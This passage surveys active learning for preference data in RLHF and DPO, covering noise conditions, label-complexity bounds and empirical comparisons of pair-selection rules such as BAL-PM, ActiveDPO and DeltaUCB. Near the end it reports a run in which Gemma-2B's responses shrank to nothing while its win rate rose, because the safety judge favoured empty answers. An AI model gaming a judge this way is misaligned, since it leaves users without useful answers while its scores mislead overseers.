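With noise, the result depends on how the probability of preferring A behaves near θ. Massart's condition requires this probability to stay at least a fixed distance c from one half for every pair. If c is 0.2, no pair is closer than 70–30. Tsybakov's condition is weaker and lets the probability approach one half. In the version that Castro and Nowak (2008), in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, use for this problem, a pair at position u close to θ satisfies

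|p(u) − ½| ≥ c |u − θ|^(κ − 1)

with a similar bound from above. The number κ measures how flat the probability is around θ. At κ = 1 it jumps across one half, which is Massart's case. At κ = 2 it crosses in a straight line, and for larger κ it flattens out.

Castro and Nowak proved that when κ is above 1, the excess error (the error beyond that of the best possible classifier) can fall no faster than n^(−κ/(2κ−2)) with n actively chosen labels. With random labels the limit is n^(−κ/(2κ−1)). The table gives these limits for n = 1,000, without constant factors.

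| Behaviour near θ | Active rate | Random rate | Active, n = 1,000 | Random, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump (κ = 1) | Exponential | 1/n | Almost 0 | 0.001 |
| Straight line (κ = 2) | 1/n | n^(−2/3) | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Flatter (κ = 3) | n^(−3/4) | n^(−3/5) | 0.006 | 0.016 |
| Very flat (κ → ∞) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | 0.032 | 0.032 |

A rough calculation gives the rates for the straight-line case. At a distance t from θ, the probability differs from one half by about t, and detecting that difference takes about 1/t² labels. An active learner can put all n labels near θ, so it can locate θ to within t = n^(−1/2). A random learner has only about nt labels within t of θ, and setting nt equal to 1/t² gives t = n^(−1/3). The excess error is proportional to t², because a wrong prediction at distance t raises the chance of error by about t, and the wrong predictions cover a stretch of length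 about t. The excess error therefore scales as 1/n for the active learner and n^(−2/3) for the random learner.

A random learner would need about 32,000 labels to reach the active learner's 0.001. In practice the gap may be smaller, because the best guarantee Castro and Nowak prove for an actual method includes a logarithmic factor, which raises 0.001 to about 0.007 at n = 1,000.

They consider the straight line the most likely case in practice, because errors in measuring the features smooth out any jump. The Bradley-Terry model also gives a straight line near one half, since the logistic function has a slope of 0.25 where it crosses that value. So if the Bradley-Terry model is right, active learning on preference pairs should in theory help, but much less than binary search suggests. The exponential gains occur in Massart's case, in which annotators are never close to evenly split and every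 ambiguous prediction comes from what the trained model has not yet learned.

The gains also shrink when the boundary has a complicated shape. With κ = 2, ten features and a boundary that is only moderately smooth (smoothness 1 in the paper's definition), the rates are n^(−2/11) for active learning and n^(−2/12) for passive learning. At n = 1,000, these are 0.28 and 0.32. An active learner needs features that make the preference rule simple, or it will use up its labels tracing the boundary one piece at a time.

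A stretch of exact ties, which annotators create when they guess below a threshold, is even harder for active learning. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) proves that under Tsybakov's condition active learning eventually needs fewer labels than random choice. *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) studies a version of the condition that allows more than one best classifier, as happens when some examples are exactly even. It finds that if the examples are also spread almost uniformly, no active learner can improve on the random rate in the settings it studies.

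### What the lower bounds rule out

The results above assume some regularity in the noise, and the limits are stricter without that assumption. *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case* (Kääriäinen, 2006) proves that if the best available model has an error rate of η, there are problems on which any active learner needs about η²/ε² labels to get within ε of that rate. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) raises this bound to dη²/ε², where d measures how flexible the class of models is. The corresponding bound is dη/ε² when the examples to label are chosen at random.

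Both bounds contain 1/ε², so halving the excess error takes four times as many labels with either method. The exponential savings in labels from binary search therefore disappear once the target ε is well below the noise rate η, but a saving by a factor proportional to η remains.

The example behind the bound resembles a preference dataset in which one pair has an obvious answer and many unrelated pairs are nearly even. With η = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, the obvious pair makes up 56% of the data, and each near tie splits about 54.5 to 45.5. Settling one near tie takes several hundred labels whether the team chooses pairs actively or at random. Active learning saves labels only by not asking about the obvious pair repeatedly, so it needs a bit less than half as many labels as random choice.

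Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proved that active learning can always achieve such a saving, which had been unclear for years. The leading term in the number of labels is always smaller than for random choice, by a factor proportional to the best achievable error rate. The guarantee is for an optimal algorithm, so it doesn't show that choosing the pairs with the smallest margins will work. The saving is also modest when preference labels are noisy, since an error rate of 0.3 is not far from 1.

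Beygelzimer and colleagues also tested a practical method in which the probability of labeling an example depends on how much the remaining candidate models disagree about it. On a spam dataset with an error of about 9%, the method did as well as random choice with 44% as many labels. On a yeast dataset with an error of about 29%, it needed 82%. On two other datasets with errors near 14%, it needed 40% and 75%, so noise doesn't fully explain the differences.

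### Annotators who can decline to answer

The theory changes if annotators can say they can't tell. In *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016) study annotators who make more mistakes, or abstain more often, as an example gets closer to the boundary.

Suppose that annotators know the answer only 1% of the time at a distance of 0.01 from the boundary. If they abstain the rest of the time, 100 questions yield one answer on average, and it is correct. If they guess instead, about half the guesses are wrong, so the correct response receives only 50.5% of the labels, and it takes on the order of 10,000 labels to distinguish that from an even split. In general, if the share of annotators who know the answer at distance t is t^γ, locating the boundary to within ε takes about ε^(−γ) questions with abstention and ε^(−2γ) with guessing, apart from logarithmic factors.

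Abstentions can replace labels. The algorithm of Yan and colleagues keeps an interval that should contain the boundary and repeatedly queries annotators at its one-quarter point, midpoint and three-quarter point. If they abstain clearly more often at the midpoint than at the one-quarter point, the boundary must be nearer the midpoint, so the algorithm drops the first quarter of the interval. It then repeats this on what is left. It doesn't need the noise level as an input.

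This works only if annotators abstain more often closer to the boundary. If they abstain 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, the abstentions don't show where in that range the boundary lies, and the algorithm has to rely on the noisy labels. The analysis also assumes that each repeated question gets an independent answer. A team collecting preference labels would need different annotators for that, and some may abstain just to save effort.

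The trained model can abstain as well. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) presents an algorithm whose final classifier can abstain, and proves that it does so only where the true label is close to a coin flip. When abstention is allowed, active learning again needs exponentially fewer labels than choosing examples at random. Abstention also prevents what the paper calls "noise-seeking" behaviour, in which a learner keeps requesting labels in a region where more labels won't settle the answer. For a preference model, abstaining would mean treating the pair as a tie.

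### A result for preference pairs

Most of this theory concerns general classification, but Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, derive a bound for preference pairs under the Bradley-Terry model. They aim to identify the better response in every pair in a fixed pool, with high probability, using as few labels as possible.

Many earlier methods label the pair whose margin has the widest confidence interval. Zhao and Jun argue that the interval's position matters too, because once the interval excludes zero, the winner is clear and the pair needs no more labels. Their simple method therefore scores each pair by the half-width of its interval minus the absolute value of its estimated margin.

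| Estimated margin and interval | Half-width | Score | Which rule would choose the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 ± 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Widest interval |
| 0.05 ± 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Smallest margin |
| 0.2 ± 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Zhao and Jun |

A label is most informative for the pair at 0.2. The winner of the pair at 2.0 is already clear despite the uncertainty, and the model has already estimated the margin of the close pair at 0.05 quite precisely.

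Their main bound makes the idea exact. Suppose a share λ of the labels goes to each pair, and let H(λ) be the resulting average information per label. After n labels, the estimated margin of a pair x has a variance of about xᵀH(λ)⁻¹x / n. The team can rank the pair once this is small compared with the square of the true margin. The number of labels therefore depends on

ρ* = min over λ of [ max over pairs of xᵀH(λ)⁻¹x / (w·x)² ]

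The maximum corresponds to the hardest pair, and the minimum to the best way of dividing the labels. Zhao and Jun give an algorithm that needs about ρ* labels, apart from constants, logarithmic factors and terms for reaching a good first estimate. They also prove a lower bound for any method with the same guarantee. ρ* is at most 2.8 times the quantity in that bound if no true margin exceeds 3, and at most 19 times if margins can reach 5. So the leading term is close to the best possible unless some pairs are very one-sided.

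One of Zhao and Jun's examples shows where the saving comes from. It has 100 pairs with unrelated features, of which 99 have a margin of 1 and one has a margin of 0.1. The number of labels needed to settle a pair is about one divided by its squared margin, again leaving out constants, so an ordinary pair takes 1 label and the close one takes 100. A method based only on the width of the intervals spreads its labels almost evenly, so it needs about 100 × 100 = 10,000. Zhao and Jun's method stops labelling each pair once its winner is clear, so it needs about 99 + 100 = 199.

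Half of those 199 labels go to a single pair that annotators split 52.5 to 47.5. If its margin were 0.01, that pair alone would need 10,000 labels. If it were an exact tie, ρ* would be infinite, because there would be no winner to identify. The theory assumes that the pool contains no exact ties, but real pools surely contain some.

Zhao and Jun trained a linear reward model on frozen embeddings from a small language model, using Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They added labels in batches of 50 and averaged the results of 50 runs. Their simple method was consistently more accurate on held-out pairs than five alternatives, including random choice. Choosing the pairs with the smallest margins did poorly at first but nearly caught up. D-optimal design, which chooses pairs to increase the total information about w, started well and then improved more slowly.

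A test on artificial data shows how badly the smallest-margin rule can fail. Of 100 pairs, 60 were easy, with margins of 0.61 to 1.00 and feature differences of length 1. The other 40 were hard, with margins of 0.045 to 0.09 and feature differences of length 0.15, all in nearly the same direction. The smallest-margin rule concentrated on those 40 and gave little information about the other directions. Even after 20,000 labels, it could establish the winner with confidence for a far smaller share of pairs than any other method. Fisher information predicts this result. A label on one of the hard pairs carries at most 0.25 × 0.15² = 0.0056, while a label on an easy pair with a margin of 0.8 carries 0.21, nearly 40 times as much. Zhao and Jun designed the pool to produce this failure, so the test doesn't show how common it is.

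### Estimating rewards, ranking pairs and improving the policy

The value of a label on a close pair also depends on what the team wants the model to do. A team that wants accurate rewards has to learn every weight, including the overall scale. Close pairs help with the trade-offs between features but carry almost no information about scale, so the team also needs clearer pairs. D-optimal design suits this goal because it selects pairs that together give information about both the trade-offs and the scale.

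Ranking pairs doesn't require knowing the scale of the weights, because doubling every weight doubles every margin but changes no winner. If the aim is to rank every pair correctly, most of the labels should go to close pairs, which are the hardest to get right.

When the goal is to improve the policy, the language model that writes the responses, the size of each mistake matters. If a reward model chooses the worse of two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1, the loss is 0.1. Repeated labels on one pair estimate its margin with a standard error of about 1/√(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of labels and p is the probability that a labeler prefers the better response. Reducing the standard error to half the margin takes about 1,600 labels when the margin is 0.1 and about 20 when it is 1. The closer pair therefore needs 80 times as many labels to prevent a loss one tenth as large.

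Near ties also matter little for accuracy if the team measures it against annotators' choices. The formula Castro and Nowak use for excess error weights a mistake on a pair by |2p − 1|, which is 0.05 at a margin of 0.1 and 0.46 at a margin of 1. Zhao and Jun instead aim to rank every pair correctly, which gives both mistakes the same weight.

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, study the policy goal directly by measuring the gap in reward between the learned policy and the best one. They show that, with a small budget, choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave a gap that doesn't shrink. For one family of problems, they prove that no method can bring the gap below the order of d/√T, where d is the number of features and T the number of labels. Their own method nearly reaches that limit. It chooses the prompts on which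 the model's estimates are most uncertain for lack of data, whether or not the responses are close.

Zhao and Jun object that such a gap depends only on the response the policy selects, so a reward model could pick the best of three responses and still rank the other two in the wrong order. The objection is fair when the other two differ a lot in quality, because reinforcement learning trains the policy on the scores of ordinary responses as well as the best ones. But it is a weak reason to collect thousands of labels on two responses of nearly equal quality.

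Their results suggest that the choice of goal matters. In a test closer to the policy goal, they used each trained reward model to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the choices. Their method beat all five alternatives at three label budgets. But its advantage over D-optimal design was smaller than its advantage over some other methods, and some of the confidence intervals in these comparisons included zero.

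A label on a near tie can still improve the policy's other responses. Suppose the true weight of detail is 1 and that of brevity is 0.9. Two responses that trade two units of brevity for two of detail differ in reward by only 0.2, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. But the same trade-off arises on every prompt, and reinforcement learning can push the policy much further than the labelled pairs did. If the policy gives up ten units of detail for ten of brevity, it loses 1.0 in reward. The label is worth buying because it provides information about the trade-off, while a label on two near-identical sentences about Canberra provides nothing as useful.

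## Choosing which pairs to send for labelling

Researchers have used active learning since the first large experiments in training deep neural networks from human preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and each task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

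"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" chose pairs using an ensemble of reward predictors, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons collected so far. Each predictor estimated which clip would win in many new pairs, and people labelled the pairs on which these predictions varied most. Like BALD, this rule selects pairs on which the models disagree, rather than pairs where every model gives both clips an equal chance of winning.

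Christiano and colleagues called the variance a crude approximation to the quantity they wanted, the expected value of an answer. Their results were mixed. In ablation experiments, which change one part of a method at a time, choosing questions this way made performance worse in some tasks.

### How the main rules choose

Active learning for language models usually runs in rounds. In each round, the current model scores the unlabelled pairs, an acquisition rule picks a batch, annotators label it, and the team retrains the model. The rule may choose the prompts, the two responses to compare, or both.

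Suppose four language models answer the same prompt, and an ensemble of reward models gives each response an estimated reward and a plausible range.

| Response | Estimated reward | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.6 to 2.0 |
| C | −1.0 | −2.5 to 0.5 |
| D | −1.5 | −1.8 to −1.2 |

Random selection picks each of the six possible pairs with equal probability. It needs no model, and because the labelled pairs represent the whole pool, the team can also use some of them to measure accuracy.

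The smallest-margin rule takes A and B. Their estimated rewards differ by 0.2, which gives A a 55% chance of winning.

Choosing by ensemble disagreement leads to a different pair. One version, InfoMax, calculates the highest and lowest plausible chance that one response beats the other, and picks the pair with the largest gap between them. C's reward exceeds D's by 2.3 in the best case for C, giving it a 91% chance of winning, and trails by 1.3 in the worst case, giving it a 21% chance. For A and B the range is only 45% to 65%, so InfoMax picks C and D. Asking about uncertain pairs can therefore mean comparing the two best responses or the two worst.

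A rule that selects the pair with the largest plausible quality gap, as DeltaUCB does, would choose A and C. A could lead C by as much as 4.7, but D by at most 4.0. The estimated gap between A and D is larger, but C's wide range makes a bigger gap with A possible.

Optimal design ignores these ranges and looks at how the responses differ. As in the discussion of Fisher information, let x be the difference in features between two responses. Let V be the sum of xxᵀ over the pairs that already have labels. The rule picks the pair with the largest

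xᵀV⁻¹x

Suppose 100 labelled pairs differ only by one unit of length, and four differ only by one unit of accuracy. A new pair that differs by one unit of length scores 1/100 = 0.01, while one that differs by one unit of accuracy scores 1/4 = 0.25. The second pair is the better choice because the team has few labels about accuracy. In this form of the rule, the score doesn't depend on how close the pair is, although some versions also weight each pair by p(1 − p).

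### Disagreement and duplicate prompts

Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement can waste labels when a team buys them in batches. If the ensemble is unsure how to judge summaries of one Reddit post, every pair of summaries of that post may get a high disagreement score. One label might be enough to resolve the uncertainty, but the scores don't change until the team has paid for the whole batch and retrained the ensemble.

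Melo and colleagues found this problem in a dataset of human comparisons of Reddit summaries, which has about 93,000 pairs but only about 14,000 distinct prompts. BALD did no better there than choosing pairs at random, and only about 70% of the prompts in each of its batches were distinct.

Their method, BAL-PM, adds a reward for unfamiliar prompts. It ranks pairs by

score = BALD score + b · [ log D − ψ(n + 1) / d ]

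The constant b sets how much unfamiliarity counts. D measures how far the prompt's embedding is from its nearest neighbours in the whole dataset, n counts the labelled prompts within that neighbourhood, and d is the number of dimensions in the embedding. ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. A prompt therefore scores well if few prompts resemble it and few of those have labels. After each choice, the method raises n for nearby prompts, which makes the next choice in the batch less likely to resemble the last one. Updating n takes almost no computation because the ensemble doesn't need retraining.

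BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict the human comparisons on Reddit equally well, and 68% fewer on comparisons of news summaries, which the model had not trained on. It also beat three methods that avoid duplicates by adding randomness to BALD. The reduction on Reddit barely changed when the backbone grew from 7 billion to 70 or 140 billion parameters, so good selection was still useful with a larger language model.

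A saving of a third is plausible for data this noisy. Melo and colleagues report that annotators typically agree on 60–75% of such comparisons. That puts the average of p(1 − p) between 0.125 and 0.20, so the formula for the saving from close examples gives a factor of 1.25 to 2. A third fewer labels is a factor of 1.5, but part of BAL-PM's saving comes from avoiding repetition, which the formula doesn't cover. The saving would probably be smaller for a pool in which every prompt appears only once.

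The experiments measured only how well the preference model predicted human choices. Melo and colleagues didn't train a language model with it, so the experiments don't show whether a language model's responses would have improved. They also warn that nonsensical prompts could score highly if their embeddings are scattered, since the method would treat each one as new.

### Choosing the largest implicit margins

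Muldrew and colleagues used DPO to train language models on pairs of the models' own responses. They preferred to select pairs with the largest implicit margins to find the models' confident mistakes. This is almost the opposite of selecting the pairs with the smallest margins.

They also tried choosing prompts by entropy, which measures how varied the model's responses are. They estimated it by averaging −log π(y) over eight sampled responses. High entropy doesn't imply that annotators would find the comparison hard. For example, a request for a poem has many possible answers, but one poem may still be much better than another. The estimate also sums the log-probabilities of all the words in a response, so it tends to favour prompts with long answers.

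The experiments used two models with about 800 million parameters. One completed film reviews in a positive tone, and the other summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 labelled the pairs and judged the results. The table gives win rates averaged over nine runs, measured against the original model for reviews and against human summaries for Reddit.

| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy | Largest margin | Entropy, then largest margin |
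|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit, 128 | 51% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Reddit, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

The rules did equally well on the first 128 labels because the model had not yet learned anything about GPT-4's preferences. After that, choosing by margin usually helped by a few points, while choosing by entropy alone made little difference.

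An inspection of the chosen pairs confirmed that many were confident mistakes, but this can't be the whole explanation for the gain. Suppose the model gives a response probability p of winning and the true probability is q. The average weight on the DPO update is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p

The expected gap between the label (0 or 1) and the model's predicted probability p is 0.50 for a pair the model considers even, whatever the true probability. For a pair at p = 0.95, the expected gap is 0.39 if the model is right 62% of the time, which is about the accuracy Yang and colleagues measured on pairs with large implicit margins. It exceeds 0.50 only if the model's confident predictions are wrong more often than right.

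In each update, however, the weight multiplies the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, and this difference is probably larger when the model scores the responses far apart. Clear pairs may also have more reliable labels. Either effect could make pairs with large margins useful even when the model already ranks most of them correctly. Muldrew and colleagues found that choosing pairs with large margins can beat choosing at random, but they didn't compare it with choosing the pairs with the smallest margins.

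### Optimal design for a language model

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applies optimal design to the language model being trained. Here x is the difference between the gradients of the two responses' implicit rewards, so it describes how a label could change that model. Each pair's score is the square root of xᵀV⁻¹x, and taking the square root doesn't change the ranking.

Computing this directly would be impractical because x has one entry for every parameter. Lin and colleagues therefore take gradients only for the small set of parameters added by LoRA, and use random projection to compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. Using fewer numbers hurt the results, and using more did not help. They also scale the gradients to the same magnitude, because otherwise the length of a response would affect its chance of selection.

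In each round, the language model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 3,000 pairs. The rule chose 50 of them, updating V after every choice so that the next pair would differ from the last. A reward model trained on human preferences then supplied the labels, and the language model trained on the labelled pairs with DPO.

The tests covered Reddit summaries and long answers to questions, with three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. ActiveDPO generally produced responses with higher average rewards than random choice or the methods of Das and colleagues and Muldrew and colleagues. Muldrew and colleagues' method did worse than random choice on the 7-billion-parameter model. Lin and colleagues suggest that large margins reveal mistakes early in training, when the implicit rewards are poor, but later belong mostly to pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

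These results are encouraging, but the same reward model supplied the labels and graded the responses, so the experiment shows faster learning of that reward model's preferences, including any mistaken ones. Lin and colleagues expect the differences between methods to shrink when the data are very noisy or the language model is larger.

Another of their experiments supports using the model itself to choose data. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on two sets of examples, then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that gave the best result for one version gave the worst for the other. A fixed list of "good" pairs may therefore suit one model and not another, even when both started as the same model.

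ActiveDPO's score leaves out p(1 − p), so it favours neither close pairs nor clear ones. Its success supports choosing pairs that cover many kinds of difference between responses, but gives little evidence about how close the responses in each pair should be.

### Why a quality gap might matter more than quality

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) offers a more direct argument for clear pairs. It proposes that preference training depends more on the difference in quality between two responses than on how good either one is. If so, even two weak responses can improve a stronger model, provided one is better than the other.

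DPO can improve a model using responses from weaker models because its loss depends on relative changes in probability. Suppose one weak model checks its arithmetic and a weaker one doesn't. Training a stronger model to prefer the first model's response can make it more likely to check its own work, even though copying either response would make it worse.

The main experiment used DPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter model on two datasets, one made of pairs of weak responses and the other the data behind Tülu 3, an openly documented language model. Much stronger models had helped produce the preferred responses in the Tülu 3 data. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred responses in the weak pairs, the model trained on the weak pairs scored 0.4 points higher on average. In another test, preferred responses from a model that was worse at mathematics raised the score on school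 mathematics problems by 5.5 points.

This result doesn't show that the largest gap is always best. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) compares choosing prompts by large reward gaps with choosing them by preference variance. Preference variance measures how much the predicted chance that one response beats the other varies across pairs of responses to the same prompt. It is zero if all the responses tie and approaches its maximum of 0.25 if every comparison is clear.

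Prompts with high preference variance gave better results than prompts with large reward gaps on two datasets and with three reward models. The advantage was greatest with the smallest and least reliable reward model. One likely reason is that a probability can't exceed one, so a single response with a far too high reward has a limited effect on the variance. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, labelled pairs from the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave slightly better results than the whole dataset (34.3 against 32.5 on one measure). Both rules avoid prompts on which all the responses tie, so neither supports spending the labelling budget on ambiguous pairs.

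### A comparison of rules in one pipeline

ActiveUltraFeedback provides the most useful comparison because it tests many selection rules on the same prompts and measures both reward models and policies. Melikidze and colleagues had 30 open-weight models from 12 families write responses to about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, which ensured large differences in quality.

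Thirty responses make 435 possible pairs for each prompt, and each rule chose one. An ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen 4-billion-parameter reward model scored every response. The average of the ensemble's scores was the reward estimate, and their standard deviation, multiplied by a constant, set the plausible range. A large AI judge then rated both responses in the chosen pair from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the response with the higher average was labelled as preferred. After every 64 prompts, the ensemble trained on the new labels.

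Besides random choice, InfoMax and DeltaUCB, the comparison included these rules:

- Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a random reward from each response's plausible range and takes the highest. It then repeats the draw to find a second response.
- MaxMinLCB takes the response with the best worst-case chance against any other, and compares it with its most dangerous rival.
- DRTS, a reversed form of DTS, takes the highest response from one draw and the lowest from another.
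- MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst, so it saves no labelling.
- DeltaQwen always compares a 32-billion-parameter model with a 0.6-billion-parameter one and assumes that the larger model's response is better. It needs no labels at all.

In the earlier example, DTS and MaxMinLCB would compare A with B. Both come from research on finding the best option in few comparisons, so they soon compare mostly strong responses.

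Two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model were trained on each rule's dataset, one as a policy with DPO and the other as a reward model. The DPO column below gives the average gain on four tests covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general quality. The last column gives the gain on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

| Rule | Judge's score, preferred response | Judge's score, other response | Gain after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
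|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | +0.111 | +0.318 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat a score difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 after DPO or 0.02 on RewardBench 2. By that standard, InfoMax was worse than random choice for training the policy but equivalent to it for training the reward model, where their scores differed by 0.019. DeltaUCB was better than both for training either model.

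The DPO results follow the quality gap quite closely. The three rules with average gaps of about 0.5 or less all did worse than random choice, which had an average gap of 0.96. All four rules with gaps above 1.6 did much better than random choice, but among those four a larger gap brought no clear benefit. The quality of the preferred response mattered less, since DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses but compared them with others that were nearly as good.

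Reward models show no such pattern. DeltaQwen had a large gap and the worst result, probably because its pairs always came from the same two models. A reward model trained on them may learn to recognise one model's style without learning much about quality in general. Random choice and InfoMax, which had smaller gaps but drew on more models, did far better.

On the other sets of prompts, InfoMax scored higher than random choice on RewardBench 2 twice, by 0.021 and 0.031, and lower once, by 0.054. After DPO, it scored lower than random choice on all four sets.

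### How firm the advantage of DeltaUCB is

Repeated runs weaken the case for DeltaUCB in reward-model training. Over five random seeds, its average gain on RewardBench 2 was +0.282, almost the same as the +0.278 for choosing pairs at random in the main comparison. The standard deviation across seeds was only 0.011, so chance doesn't easily explain the higher figure of +0.339.

Tuning may explain part of it. Melikidze and colleagues tried up to 12 combinations of settings for each active rule and kept those that scored best on the final tests, separately for policies and reward models. Random choice has no such settings. The repeated runs may have used settings that suited DPO better. But DeltaUCB also beat random choice on the other three sets of prompts, by 0.023 to 0.039, so it may still have a small advantage for reward models.

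The advantage after DPO is more secure. DeltaUCB averaged +0.101 over the five seeds, still more than twice the gain from random selection. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DeltaUCB or DRTS gave better policies than training on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 pairs to match the result from a full dataset collected without active selection.

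However, DeltaUCB's lead over random choice varied widely between tests. About two thirds of its average lead came from AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares responses for general quality, and most of the rest came from truthfulness. In mathematics, DeltaUCB gained 0.040 and random choice gained 0.024. In instruction following, random choice was very slightly ahead.

The lead also depends on the training method. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the comparison with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to the DPO loss.

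| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |

With the full dataset, DeltaUCB's lead over random choice nearly disappeared under both IPO and SimPO, though it reached its best results with fewer pairs. A team that uses either method and has plenty of labels may therefore gain little from DeltaUCB. InfoMax remained a poor choice, and with IPO it reduced the model's mathematics score from 0.758 to almost zero.

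A rule that selects pairs with large gaps also needs a pool that contains such pairs. DRTS gained just 0.017 after DPO when only the 15 largest models supplied responses, compared with 0.073 with the 15 smallest and 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest. Using only those ten models could save compute, because generating the responses took about 600 GPU-hours, compared with 32 for the active learning loop. But many teams take both responses from the model they are training, and those responses may be too similar for such a rule to help.

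The AI judge scored each response separately and chose the one with the higher score, so its choices between close responses didn't vary as people's do. The poor results for small gaps may therefore come from comparisons that contain little for DPO to learn, or from preferences peculiar to the judge, rather than from random human errors.

### When random choice is hard to beat

Oh and colleagues compared random selection with one active rule in online DPO, in which the model keeps generating new responses as it trains. The active rule first selects the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest implicit margins. The experiments used four models of up to 7 billion parameters and 10,000 examples for each task. The judges included a weak reward model, a stronger one, one designed for safety, and three versions of GPT-5.

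The study covers 27 combinations of task, judge and model. Choosing pairs at random gave a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of them, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. With the full GPT-5 as judge, a 7-billion-parameter model won 54.7% of comparisons against its starting version after training on random pairs, and 49.0% after training on actively chosen pairs.

Active selection was also about 20 times slower than random choice, taking 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training instead of 9. Most of the extra time goes into generating and scoring candidates that the model never trains on. This overhead is hard to justify when an AI judge can label more pairs cheaply. It would matter less with expert human labels, because three minutes of computing could cost little compared with the labels, but the selection rule would still have to choose better pairs than random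 choice does.

Win rates alone can be misleading. In one run with the safety judge, the average response from Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, shrank from 206 characters to nothing, while its win rate rose above 70% because the judge preferred empty responses. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard tests of general ability.

On those tests, active selection prevented some collapses. When Gemma-2B was trained to be harmless with the safety judge, its accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with random choice and didn't fall with active selection. With the weak judge, it fell by 12.4 points with random choice and 0.4 with active selection. But each average covers only three runs, so the 9.6-point fall could come from one run that lost almost 30 points and two that lost nothing.

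The protection wasn't consistent. On UltraFeedback with the stronger reward model as judge, Gemma-2B lost over 9 points on average under both rules. With the weak judge, a 3-billion-parameter model lost 9.4 points with active selection but gained 1.1 with random choice. More runs would be needed to tell whether active selection makes training more stable or did better in a few cases by chance.

Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs do well because the model's own responses are already varied and relevant. Another explanation, based on the results with DRTS, is that responses from a single model may vary too little for any selection rule to find many useful gaps in quality.

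The study is evidence against only one active learning rule. It didn't test sending ambiguous pairs for labelling, because the rule's second step chooses the pairs that the model considers *least* ambiguous.

### Reward models and policies need different pairs

The studies use such different designs that their percentages can't be compared directly.

| Study | Source of responses | Annotator | Trained model | Result against random choice |
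|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | Existing summaries | People | Preference model | A third fewer labels |
| Muldrew and colleagues | Model in training | GPT-4 | Policy | Win rate usually a few points higher |
| Lin and colleagues | Model in training | Reward model | Policy | Higher average reward |
| Melikidze and colleagues, with DeltaUCB | 30 other models | AI judge | Both | Better policy with DPO, small or no gain for the reward model |
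| Oh and colleagues | Model in training | Reward models and GPT-5 | Policy | No consistent gain |

The evidence favours labelling a variety of pairs when training a reward model, because the model has to score many kinds of responses and so benefits from labels on many prompts and from many sources. BAL-PM suggests that choosing pairs on which an ensemble disagrees can help if the selection rule also avoids repetition. InfoMax suggests that choosing by disagreement alone is about as good as choosing at random, at least when the prompts are fixed and the rule chooses only the responses. The two results are compatible, because much of BAL-PM's advantage came from choosing different prompts, which wasn't possible in InfoMax.

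For policies trained directly with DPO, the evidence best supports choosing pairs with a clear difference in quality. A policy doesn't need to rank every pair of responses, and a clear comparison indicates which kind of response to make more likely. But this advice rests mainly on experiments with AI judges and with pools that contain both strong and very weak models. It is less certain when people do the judging, when the training method is different, or when both responses come from the same model.

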